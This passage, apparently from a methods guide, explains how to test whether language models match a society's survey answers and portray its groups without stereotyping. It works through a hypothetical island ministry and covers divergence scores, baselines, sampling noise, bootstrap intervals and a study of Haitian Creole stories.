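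The island's survey could include a few reversed questions so the ministry has human answers to compare with the model's. If the survey is already complete, the tester can reverse the numbering for half of the model's questions. Meyer and colleagues suggest this as an easy substitute but have not tested it. In their study, reversing the numbering for every question did not solve the problem.

### Whether results carry over to other questions and uses

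A ministry will want to draw conclusions about questions it did not ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested five leading models on this and related points in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). According to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary of the study, the models' answers were not stable, a match on some cultural questions did not carry over to others, and prompts did not reliably steer the models towards a given culture. The ministry can check whether a match carries over by setting aside a third of the survey questions, choosing its model and prompt with the rest, and then scoring them on the questions it set aside. If the match is much worse there, the good score on the first set came from fitting the prompt to particular questions.

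Models' rankings are more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues built GYROval, a benchmark of 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Half contrast obedience with personal freedom, and half contrast religious with secular attitudes. A model's score is the share of its choices that favour personal freedom or secular attitudes. Each scenario puts the model in one of four roles. The average score of 20 models was 80% when they judged somebody's behaviour, 67% when they gave advice, 62% when they chose on a person's behalf and 57% when they acted as an agent.

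The models' rankings agreed across roles more than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but models in the middle of the rankings moved by 9 to 14 places between roles, and T-Lite went from 19th to 4th. The average rank correlation between roles was 0.65 for freedom and 0.35 for secular attitudes. Each role had its own scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would have had correlations of only about 0.80 and 0.56. Language and temperature mattered less. When 11 of the models answered in Russian instead of English, their scores moved by 3 to 4 points on average. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

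A stable ranking can help a ministry find the least permissive of 20 models, but it doesn't show whether any of them answers as the islanders would, because GYROval has no human answers for comparison. If islanders had answered its scenarios and 67% of their choices had been at the freer or more secular end, the average model would match that figure as an adviser and exceed it by 13 points as a judge. Parents will use the ministry's assistant for advice, so the ministry should test it as an adviser.

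Part of the difference between roles may come from the scenarios, because Didenko and colleagues did not present the same situation in all four roles. They also kept the options in a fixed order after a pilot test found no substantial effect of order. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that they could classify automatically, the freer or more secular action came second. A model that tended to choose the second option regardless of its content would have looked liberal in every role and in both languages, and its high rank would have been stable. If the ministry writes its own scenarios, it should use each one in every role and present the two actions in both orders.

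## Scoring the match between model and society

Once a model's answers are stable, a tester can compare how often the model and the survey respondents chose each answer to a question. A score expresses how closely the two match as a single number. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Suppose the island's survey asks how important religion is in people's lives, on a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). Among the islanders, 40% choose option 1, 30% choose option 2, 20% choose option 3 and 10% choose option 4. Model A picks option 2 in every run. Model B's shares for the four options are 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%.

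### What each score measures and misses

The simplest score is the difference of means. The islanders' average answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.0. Model B averages 1.65, which is 0.35 points lower, and the sign of the difference shows that it portrays the islanders as more religious than they are. But the score ignores how much the islanders disagree with each other, so model A, which also averages 2.0, gets a perfect score even though 70% of islanders chose a different option.

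Correlation across items compares the model's average answers to many questions with the society's. It is high if the model gives higher numbers where people do, even if its answers are too high or too low overall, or too close together or too far apart. Suppose islanders average 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 on four questions, and a model averages 2.75, 3.0, 3.25 and 3.5. The correlation is 1, yet the model is off by almost 0.9 points on average and halves the differences between the questions. A high correlation may also reflect only what people share everywhere, such as caring more about family than about politics.

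In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) measured level, spread and pattern separately. They asked four models to estimate how appropriate people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error, 0.68 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but the lowest correlation across societies, 0.23. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger error, 0.85 points, but the highest correlation, 0.33. On these figures, Claude would be better for estimating the level of acceptance in one society, and Gemini for guessing which societies are more accepting than others.

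Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole response distributions. If $p_i$ is the islanders' share for option $i$, $q_i$ the model's share and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

*Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) gives an intuitive reading of the JSD. If a coin toss decides whether you see an islander's answer or the model's, the JSD is how many bits of uncertainty about its source that answer removes on average. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no options. The JSD is 0.49 for model A and 0.027 for model B, so it ranks B closer to the islanders, whereas the difference of means ranked A closer.

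Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a society chose option 1, a model that always chose option 2 and one that always chose option 4 would both have a JSD of 1, although the first model's answer is much closer to the society's.

The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, takes the order into account. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. With ordered options, this is the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

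$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \left| F_P(j) - F_Q(j) \right|$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $F_P(j)$ and $F_Q(j)$ are the shares of islanders and of model answers at option $j$ or below. These shares are 40%, 70% and 90% for the islanders, and 55%, 85% and 95% for model B. The gaps add up to 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.35, so the average answer has to move about a third of an option. The distance for model A is 0.8.

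The earth mover's distance assumes that neighbouring options are equally far apart, but the gap between "very important" and "rather important" may differ from the gap between other neighbouring options. It can also give the same score to a model whose answer nobody chose and a model whose answer is common. If a society splits evenly between options 1 and 4, a model that always chooses 2 and a model that always chooses 1 both have a distance of 1.5, even though half the population chose 1 and nobody chose 2. JSD is 1 for the model that always chooses 2 and 0.31 for the model that always chooses 1.

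The best score for a question depends mainly on its answer options. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the earth mover's distance for ordered options and a version of JSD for unordered ones, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the earth mover's distance for a ten-point scale. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both types of score and their average. Reporting both separately is safer, because a reader can't tell from an average which kind of error a model made.

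Scores from different papers may not be comparable even if both report JSD. Some researchers use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Others use natural logarithms, which give the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Many then subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. After this subtraction, Model B's score is 0.973 using bits, 0.981 using nats and 0.836 using the square root of the value in bits.

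### Baselines

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that, without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a given distance means that two distributions are similar. Even a score as high as 0.973 is therefore hard to interpret alone, so the table compares the two models with three predictions that require no model. The neighbour's shares and the regional mean are invented.

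| Prediction for the island | Shares for options 1 to 4 | Difference of means | Earth mover's distance | 1 − JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The larger neighbour's survey | 35%, 35%, 20%, 10% | +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.997 |
| Mean of several Caribbean surveys | 30%, 30%, 25%, 15% | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.989 |
| Model B | 55%, 30%, 10%, 5% | −0.35 | 0.35 | 0.973 |
| Uniform answers | 25% each | +0.50 | 0.50 | 0.960 |
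| Model A | 100% for option 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.507 |

On this question, model B does only slightly better than assuming every option is equally popular, and worse than copying the neighbour's survey, so the ministry would learn more about islanders from the neighbour's published results. Uniform answers score 0.960 because islanders' answers are spread across all four options. If 95% of islanders had chosen option 1, uniform answers would score much lower, so the tester has to compute the baselines for each question.

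To estimate roughly the highest score a model can be expected to reach, the tester splits the survey respondents at random and scores one half as a prediction of the other, since the halves differ only by chance. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) made a similar comparison using labels that people and models assigned to texts. It measured the difference between sets of labels by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), where lower means closer. The models' combined labels had a JSD of 0.39 from the human labels, compared with an average of 0.35 between two groups of human labels and 0.69 for a randomised baseline. The models were therefore nearly as close to people as people were to each other.

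Eriksson and colleagues used split halves to find the correlation that a perfect prediction could reach with their survey averages. It was 0.90 rather than 1, because about a fifth of the variation between societies came from the choice of respondents. The models' answers also varied between runs. Correcting for both sources of noise raised GPT-5.4's correlation from 0.24 to 0.33, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 0.23 to 0.26, because Claude's answers were very consistent between runs.

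A small human sample is another useful baseline. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey answers and found that even very small, skewed samples of people gave more reliable estimates than the models. If the same is true on the island, a ministry that can afford a few dozen interviews should do them instead of relying on a model. That comparison used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is worth repeating with newer ones.

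Baselines also help with correlations across items. Eriksson and colleagues subtracted each scenario's average across societies from both the survey figure and the model's estimate, then correlated the remainders. The tester on the island can do the same with the regional mean. If islanders average 0.3 points above the region on obedience and 0.2 below it on leisure, a model will score well only if it gets these differences right, not if it copies the regional mean.

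### Noise from small samples

So far the islanders' shares have been exact, but a survey only estimates them. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, point out that an estimated JSD is above zero on average even when the true distributions are identical. JSD can't be negative, so a sample with too many religious people raises it and so does one with too few, and the errors don't cancel out.

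The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model's shares $p_i$ are exactly right, and a survey of $n$ people finds shares $\hat{p}_i$. For small differences,

$$\text{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(\hat{p}_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

in nats. The factor is 1/8 because each distribution lies only half the difference away from the midpoint, which makes the squared distance a quarter as large, and the expansion of the logarithm contributes another half. In a simple random sample, the average of $(\hat{p}_i - p_i)^2$ is $p_i(1-p_i)/n$. Dividing by $p_i$ leaves $(1-p_i)/n$, and adding this up over $k$ options gives $(k-1)/n$. Therefore

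$$E[\text{JSD}] \approx \frac{k-1}{8n} \text{ nats}$$

Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits. In *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026) also derive how much the JSD varies around this average, using the chi-square distribution. The table applies both results to a question with four options and a model that is exactly right.

| Respondents (effective sample) | Average JSD in bits | Average score, 1 − JSD | JSD that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
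|---|---|---|---|
| 526 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.047 |
| 11 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 0.128 |

In the earlier example, 1,000 interviews with ten people in each village give an effective sample of 526. Ziems and colleagues kept groups as small as 30 in their data, and Jian and colleagues kept groups as small as 11. The formula is rough at 11. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise expecting at least five respondents for every option, but only about one in eleven islanders would choose option 4. Calculating the result for every possible sample of 11, given the island's shares, gives an average of about 0.06, compared with 0.049 from the formula.

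Small societies can look worse represented than they are when their survey samples are small. If a model is exactly right about both a small island and a large country, but the island's groups have 11 respondents and the country's have 526, the model will score about 0.95 for the island and 0.999 for the country. A reader could easily mistake this difference for bias against small states.

In published comparisons, noise probably explains only a small part of the differences in score between countries. Jian and colleagues' samples range from 1,000 people in Chile, Cyprus and Uruguay to 4,018 in Canada. If each sample were split into 20 equal groups and each question had five options, noise would lower accuracy by only about 0.01 more for the smallest samples than for Canada. The gaps in accuracy between the best and worst countries were ten times as large. Eriksson and colleagues found that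 less developed societies had both larger model errors and noisier survey averages, but adjusting for noise changed the correlation between error and development by no more than 0.03 for any of the four models. A test that divides a small island's sample by age, sex and language is more vulnerable to noise, because some of its groups will have only a dozen people.

The formula also converts a score into an equivalent number of interviews. A random sample of 20 islanders has an average JSD of about 0.027, the same as model B's. On this question, model B is therefore equivalent to about 20 interviews and the neighbour's survey to about 210. Model A is equivalent to one, because its result is the same as interviewing a single islander who chose option 2.

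A survey may be too small to tell two societies apart on a single question. The neighbour's JSD from the island is 0.0026 bits. With an effective sample of 526, chance alone would produce a value at least that high slightly more than 5% of the time. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) gives a number of independent answers that is always enough to tell which of two known distributions they came from. To keep the chance of error to at most 5%, 160 answers are enough to separate islanders from model B, but separating islanders from their neighbours could take up to about 1,670.

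The earth mover's distance has the same problem, and its noise shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the sample size. A model that matched the island's true shares exactly would still have an average distance of about 0.04 with 526 respondents and 0.3 with 11. The neighbour's true distance of 0.05 is barely larger than the noise even in the bigger sample.

Counting the model's answers instead of reading its probabilities adds noise too. The formula then becomes $(k-1)/8$ times $(1/n + 1/r)$, where $r$ is the number of runs. Twenty runs would add about 0.027 bits, as much as model B's entire JSD. A thousand runs would add only 0.0005, and extra runs cost less than extra interviews.

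The easiest way to correct for noise in the survey is to subtract $(k-1)/(8n)$ from the JSD, but this makes bad models look better than they are. The formula assumes that the model is right, and for model A it subtracts about three times as much as the noise adds.

A better way is the bootstrap, which *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* applies to JSD. The tester draws respondents at random from the survey sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Suppose the original JSD is 0.030 and 1,000 resamples average 0.035. Resampling has added 0.005, and the original sampling presumably added about as much, so the corrected value is 0.025. With only 11 respondents, however, the sample may include no one who chose a particular option, and resampling can't correct for that.

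The most transparent way to compare societies is to match their sample sizes. If the survey reached 100 islanders and 1,000 people in a neighbouring society, the tester can score the model against 100 randomly chosen neighbours, repeat this several hundred times with new random samples, and average the scores. Sampling noise then affects both societies' scores about equally. If the surveys used different designs, the tester should match effective sample sizes rather than numbers of interviews.

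### Uncertainty

An overall score averages many questions, and both the questions and the respondents could have been different. To measure this uncertainty, the tester can resample both many times, recalculating the average score in each round. After about 2,000 rounds, the tester corrects for the upward shift that resampling causes and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. If the interviewers worked village by village, each round should draw whole villages instead of individual respondents.

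Resampling questions is necessary only if the claim goes beyond the questions in the survey. A ministry that wants to know how well a model predicts answers to the survey's 30 questions can resample the respondents alone. If it wants to conclude that the model reflects the islanders' values in general, it also needs to resample the questions, because they are a sample, usually a small one, of those that could have been asked.

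Resampling to estimate uncertainty should keep questions on the same topic together, because a model that misjudges opinion on divorce will probably misjudge opinion on abortion too. The 150 scenarios in Eriksson and colleagues' study combine 15 behaviours with ten situations. One measure in the study compares the size of GPT-5's estimated differences between societies with the size of the real ones, and its value was 0.49. The interval was 0.42 to 0.57 when single scenarios were resampled and widened to 0.38 to 0.62 when whole behaviours were.

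The tester should compare the model with the neighbour baseline question by question, so that differences in question difficulty cancel out. Suppose the model's JSD is lower than the neighbour's by an average of 0.010 across 30 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the differences. The margin of error is ±0.011, so the model may be no better than the neighbour's survey. With 100 questions, the margin would be ±0.006 and the same average difference would show a clear advantage.

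Repeated answers from a model can make results look far more certain than they are. If a tester asks 40 questions 200 times each, the 8,000 answers still cover only 40 questions. Suppose half of the answers favor the traditional side, and that share varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points, while treating each question as the unit of analysis gives 4.8 points, about eight times as much. The same design effect arises when survey respondents are clustered in villages.

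*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) accounts for related answers by grouping them when it calculates standard errors. It groups human answers by respondent, because each person rated up to eight descriptions, and model answers by description, with 200 answers to each. Comparisons between models are also limited by how few models there are. Didenko and colleagues note that standard corrections need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate can have a rate of 8 to 12%.

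Testing every question separately produces false alarms as well. If a model were exactly right on all 160 questions in a benchmark, a test at the 5% level would still flag about eight of them. Jian and colleagues corrected many of their significance tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The tester sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

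$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

and flags that result and all those before it. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags three questions, whereas an uncorrected test would flag four.

The number of flagged questions is a poor measure of how well a model represents a society, because it depends on the sample size. A test would almost certainly detect model B's error with 526 respondents, but would detect it only about a third of the time with 30. This count therefore makes a small society look better represented, and an uncorrected JSD makes it look worse represented, even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. In *Synthetic social data*, 94.4% of 90 comparisons between a model and the survey showed a significant difference. That is far more than chance would produce, but the percentage doesn't measure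 how large the differences were.

### The evenness index

A model can score well on average and badly for particular countries. Jian and colleagues measure this with an index that divides the standard deviation of the country accuracies by their mean:

$$Eq_{CV} = \frac{\sigma_A}{\mu_A}$$

A country's accuracy is its average value of 1 − JSD. The index is the standard deviation of these accuracies divided by their mean, so a lower index means that the model is more equally accurate across countries. If a model scores 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for three countries, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.041 and the index is 0.054.

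A model that is equally bad for every country does very well on this index. A model that scores 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 for the same countries has an index of 0.016, so it looks more than three times as even, though it is worse for all three. Jian and colleagues warn of this problem and report average accuracy alongside the index.

In their own results, Mistral-7B, with an index of 0.036, looks more even than GLM-4-9B, with 0.049. But the gaps and ratios they report between each model's best and worst countries imply that GLM-4-9B scored about 0.66 for its worst country, roughly what Mistral-7B scored for its best. GLM-4-9B would therefore have represented people in almost any of the 59 countries better, even though its index makes it look less fair.

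Jian and colleagues also combine the two measures by taking the square root of the average JSD multiplied by the index. This only partly solves the problem. ChatGLM3-6B gets the best combined score (0.096, compared with 0.113 for GLM-4-9B, where lower is better), but GLM-4-9B has higher average accuracy (0.74 compared with 0.68) and scores about 0.05 higher in its worst country than ChatGLM3-6B does in its own worst country.

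The index can also hide large differences when all the scores are close to 1. If a model scores 0.99 for a large country and 0.95 for the island, the index is 0.02, lower than for any of the nine models in the study's main comparison. But the model's JSD for the island is five times its JSD for the large country. The ministry should therefore ask for the island's own score, with its baselines and margin of error, before it considers any index of evenness.

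## Testing for stereotyped portrayals

A model can score well for the island as a whole while exaggerating the differences between its groups. Suppose the ministry tests a model with 1,000 persona prompts, three quarters describing creole speakers and one quarter describing English speakers. The model chooses obedience as a quality for children for 70% of the personas, the same share as among the islanders. The islanders' figure combines 80% of creole speakers and 40% of English speakers. But a model that chose obedience for 93% of the creole-speaking personas and none of the English-speaking ones would also reach about 70%.

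This model exaggerates a real difference between groups. Other models flatten a group by making its members too similar, or describe it as an outsider would. A tester can detect flattening by comparing the variance of the model's answers with that of people's answers, and exaggeration by measuring how strongly answers depend on traits such as language. To detect an outsider's view, the tester compares the model's writing with writing by members of the group.

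### Variation and exaggerated differences

The variance of a set of answers is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \sum_g w_g(\mu_g - \mu)^2 + \sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $\mu_g$ its average answer, $\sigma_g^2$ the variance within it and $\mu$ the overall average. The first sum measures differences between groups, and the second measures disagreement within them.

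For obedience, the total variance is 0.21 for both the islanders and the model. For a yes-or-no question, this total depends only on the overall share of yes answers. A tester who compared only the totals would miss that home language accounts for 14% of the islanders' variance but 78% of the model's, and that the model's answers vary about a quarter as much within language groups as the islanders' do.

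The total variance is more informative on a scale with more options, because answers with the same average can have different variances. On the four-option question about religion, the islanders' answers have an average of 2.0 and a variance of 1.0. If 20% of personas choose option 1, 60% choose option 2 and 20% choose option 3, their average is also 2.0, but their variance is 0.4.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, applied both tests to 14,000 respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. They turned each respondent into a persona with 31 attributes, including 21 answers about personal values, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. They then measured how well the attributes predicted the people's answers and the models' answers. In the table, the total variance of people's answers is 1.

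| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Variance that the attributes predict | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |

The attributes determined Gemini's answers about three times as strongly as they determined people's, even though Gemini's total was close to the human one. The models' answers also followed fewer independent patterns, about five across the 15 questions compared with nearly ten for people. Both models tended to rely on whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. People who value following rules may still not want obedient children, but a model that works this way will seldom portray them.

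Random errors make people's answers harder to predict, but they can't explain the whole gap. Even if half the variance in people's answers were error, the attributes would predict only about 38% of the rest, compared with 70% of Gemini's variance and 73% of GPT-5-mini's. The prompts may have contributed, though, because they always placed the personal values just before the question and told the model to play a "consumer", an odd role for questions about religion or trust.

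Newer models can have the same problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three models on American political surveys. Party allegiance explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers also varied less within each party, with a standard deviation 41 to 91% of the human figure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, tested in October 2026, had the most extreme result on both measures. It answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent, whereas the other two models answered each question separately.

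A model can also get the direction of an association wrong. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models pictures of the same person in different surroundings and asked what values the person held. Compared with the World Values Survey, several models reversed the relationship between socioeconomic status and respect for authority. A tester should therefore check the direction of each association as well as its size.

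Small samples limit both tests. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, the variance estimated from 100 islanders has a margin of error of about ±28%, so a model-to-human variance ratio of 0.8 could be due to chance. For a subgroup of 25 respondents, the margin is about ±57%. The ministry also could not estimate the effects of 31 attributes from 100 people. It would do better to choose two or three traits in advance, such as language, age and church.

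### Comparing the model with what members write

People writing online rarely state their identity, so a phrase such as "a person with impaired vision" is at least as likely to come from someone writing about that group as from a member of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that a model told to speak as a member of a group will therefore often sound like an outsider.

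They tested this with 3,200 participants in the United States and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. For 16 identities, they collected free-text answers from group members, from outsiders imitating a member, and from the models. They asked, for example, what life is like for someone with that identity, and what the person thinks about immigration. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations.

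Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per group for the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. The six measures summarise the same answers, so the 24 results are not independent. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models' answers were not significantly closer to the imitations when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, perhaps because identity made little difference to those answers.

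The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible categories. Raising the temperature didn't solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 was already writing nonsense, but its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

The ministry could ask 100 creole speakers to write or record what they would do about a child who ignores instructions. It could then ask 100 outsiders to answer as they imagine an islander would, and see which set the model's answers resemble more. The two sets need to be the same size, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match. Software that measures similarity may handle creole badly, so islanders should judge a sample of the comparisons by hand.

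Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measure caricature without any human writing. A model first writes posts on a topic as an unspecified person, then as the persona with no topic, and finally as the persona on the topic. Software scores how far each set leans from the topic's typical words towards the persona's. If these scores are $c_t$, $c_p$ and $c_{pt}$, the exaggeration is

$$E = \frac{c_{pt} - c_t}{c_p - c_t}$$

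An exaggeration of 0 means that the persona's posts read like anybody's on the topic, and 1 means that they read like the model's generic portrayal of the group. For a creole-speaking islander posting about school uniforms, if $c_t$ is −0.2, $c_p$ is 0.4 and $c_{pt}$ is 0.1, the exaggeration is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, so the posts are halfway between anybody's posts about school uniforms and the model's generic islander.

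A caricature must also be recognisable, so Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish text simulating each persona from text simulating an unspecified person. In interviews simulated with GPT-4, the classifier was more than 95% accurate on average for each of 15 personas, compared with 50% for guessing. In simulated forum posts, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas were the most exaggerated. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, so a question about bedtimes would probably produce less than one about family life.

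The method can miss a stereotype because it compares a model's output only with other output from the same model. When GPT-4 wrote posts as a woman, they contained gender stereotypes, including enthusiasm for a new vacuum cleaner, but had low exaggeration scores. A low score therefore can't replace a comparison with what people in the group write.

### Finding the words that mark a group

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) look for words that a model uses much more often for one group than for another. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write 2,700 self-descriptions by imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender. They then compared each group's descriptions with those of white people, men, or both, whom writers in English often treat as the default.

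Suppose a word occurs $a$ times among $n_1$ words about one group and $b$ times among $n_2$ words about another. The log-odds difference and its approximate z-score are

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{n_1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{n_2-b}, \qquad z \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}}$$

If "resilient" accounts for 60 of 500 adjectives about Haitian characters and 10 of 500 about French characters, the log-odds difference is ln(60/440) − ln(10/490) = 1.90. The odds of an adjective being "resilient" are about 6.7 times as high for Haitian characters. The standard error is √(1/60 + 1/10) = 0.34, so z is about 5.6, well above the cut-off of 1.96.

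The full method adds a prior, a small set of extra counts based on how common each word is in other texts. This keeps rare words from looking more distinctive than they are. If the prior adds 100 adjectives to each group, 7 of them "resilient", the log-odds difference falls to 1.46 and z to 5.4, so the conclusion doesn't change. A word that occurs three times for one group and never for the other would have an infinite log-odds difference without a prior. If the prior adds 0.3 occurrences to each count, the difference is 2.40 but z is only 1.3.

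In a list of 200 adjectives, up to about five could pass the cut-off by chance, so a tester should look for a pattern rather than rely on a single word. The z-score shows only that a model describes two groups differently, and some differences are accurate.

Cheng and colleagues used published lists of stereotypical attributes to compare the models' descriptions of Black and white people with descriptions by human participants. The models used more of the listed words than the participants did. In descriptions of Black people, the models used only listed words that sound positive or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic", whereas the participants used a wider range.

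### Haitian and French characters

Clervilsson and Guo used this z-score in their study of Haitian Creole, which also tested cultural knowledge. Four native speakers, two of them living in Haiti, listed Haitian foods, music groups, music types, festivals, political figures, authors and places. Native speakers also wrote sentences with a gap for the model to fill. Some sentences mentioned Haiti, such as one about the dish that every Haitian household cooks on 1 January. Others, such as "I made a ..." in a question about today's cooking, gave no cultural clue.

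The study scored medium and large models from the French company Mistral on four measures.

- Specificity is the share of answers on the Haitian list when the sentence mentions Haiti.
- Bias is the share of answers not on the list when the sentence gives no cultural clue.
- Diversity is the number of different Haitian answers divided by the total number of Haitian answers.
- Variation is the number of different answers to a prompt across ten runs, divided by ten.

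Suppose a model fills a gap in a sentence that mentions Haiti. In ten runs, it answers *griyo* (fried pork) five times, *diri kole* (rice and beans) twice and pizza three times. Specificity is 7/10, diversity is 2/7 and variation is 3/10.

The medium model had less bias than the large one, and higher specificity in most categories. The large model gave almost exclusively non-Haitian answers on several kinds of sentence without a cultural clue. It generally had higher diversity, which Clervilsson and Guo interpret as broader knowledge. The higher diversity could be an effect of the formula, because a model that gives only one Haitian answer automatically has a diversity of 1.

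The medium model did better in French on the whole, but the comparison isn't quite fair. ChatGPT produced the French lists of foods and music groups, while native speakers drew up the Haitian ones. An answer also had to match a list entry exactly. A model that wrote "Port-au-Prince" instead of the Creole *Potoprens* could lose the point despite naming the right city, so a difference in spelling could look like a gap in cultural knowledge.

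To test for stereotypes, Clervilsson and Guo had the medium model write short stories in Haitian Creole about a day in a character's life. They took 150 Haitian and 150 French first names from Wikidata, and the prompt gave the character's name and nationality. Other stories mentioned only a food the character ate or a musician they listened to. The same model then picked five adjectives for each story. The table shows some of the adjectives with the highest z-scores.

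| What the prompt mentioned | Haitian version | French version |
|---|---|---|
| Name and nationality | hardworking, resilient, generous, modest | melancholic, reserved, thoughtful, methodical |
| Food | resourceful, resilient, greedy, desperate | delicate, nostalgic, gentle, gourmet |
| Musician | hardworking, joyful, determined, strong | melancholic, nostalgic, dreamy, calm |

The Haitian characters were often poor as well. In one story, Wilson puts on a worn-out shirt and broken shoes and leaves with a little salt and water in a plastic bag. His French counterpart, Hugo, drinks a black coffee and has a slight headache after an evening watching a film on the sofa. The differences were weaker when the prompt mentioned only food or music. However, those prompts didn't state a nationality, so the model was responding to the food or the musician.

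This is good evidence that one model writes different stories about Haitians and French people. The researchers tested stories systematically only with Mistral's medium model, so the result may not hold for other models. A more serious weakness is that the same model chose the adjectives describing the characters. If it associates Haitians with resilience, it may call a character resilient even where the story gives little reason to. The researchers broadly found the same pattern when they read the stories themselves, but a stronger test would remove names and nationalities from the stories and have Haitian readers choose the adjectives.

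Creole spelling also affects these results. The list for French food includes both *sansib* and *sensib*, two spellings of "sensitive", and splitting a word's count between spellings usually lowers its z-score. The lists also contain words that aren't adjectives, such as "husband" and "describe".

Clervilsson and Guo also conclude that French characters had a broader range of identities. The stories they quote support this, but the adjectives don't. Each list for names and nationalities has 19 words, and the brooding, nostalgic Frenchman is also a stereotype. The z-score shows which words distinguish the groups, not how varied the characters within a group are. To measure variety, a tester could count the different adjectives in equal numbers of stories or compare the plots. Stories by Haitian writers would also help, since they may also feature hard work and hardship.

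### Why positive traits can be stereotypes

Most of the words describing the named Haitian characters are compliments, so a check for insults or negative language would not flag them. The same was true in *Marked Personas*, where the average sentiment of the descriptions was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the words that marked a group was negative.

Positive descriptions can also stereotype a group. If the model describes 60 of 100 Haitian characters as resilient, it leaves less room for characters who are bored, vain or funny. Resilience also implies hardship, so mentioning it repeatedly portrays Haitians as people to whom bad things happen. Cheng and colleagues cite research linking the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. They also argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal.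 If a parent on the island asks for help with an exhausting child, the model could praise their strength without giving them the address of a clinic, which is what they need.

Praise can also single a group out. GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinguishing word only for women. People rarely remark on a man's independence if they take it for granted, so mentioning it only for women suggests that women are not usually independent.

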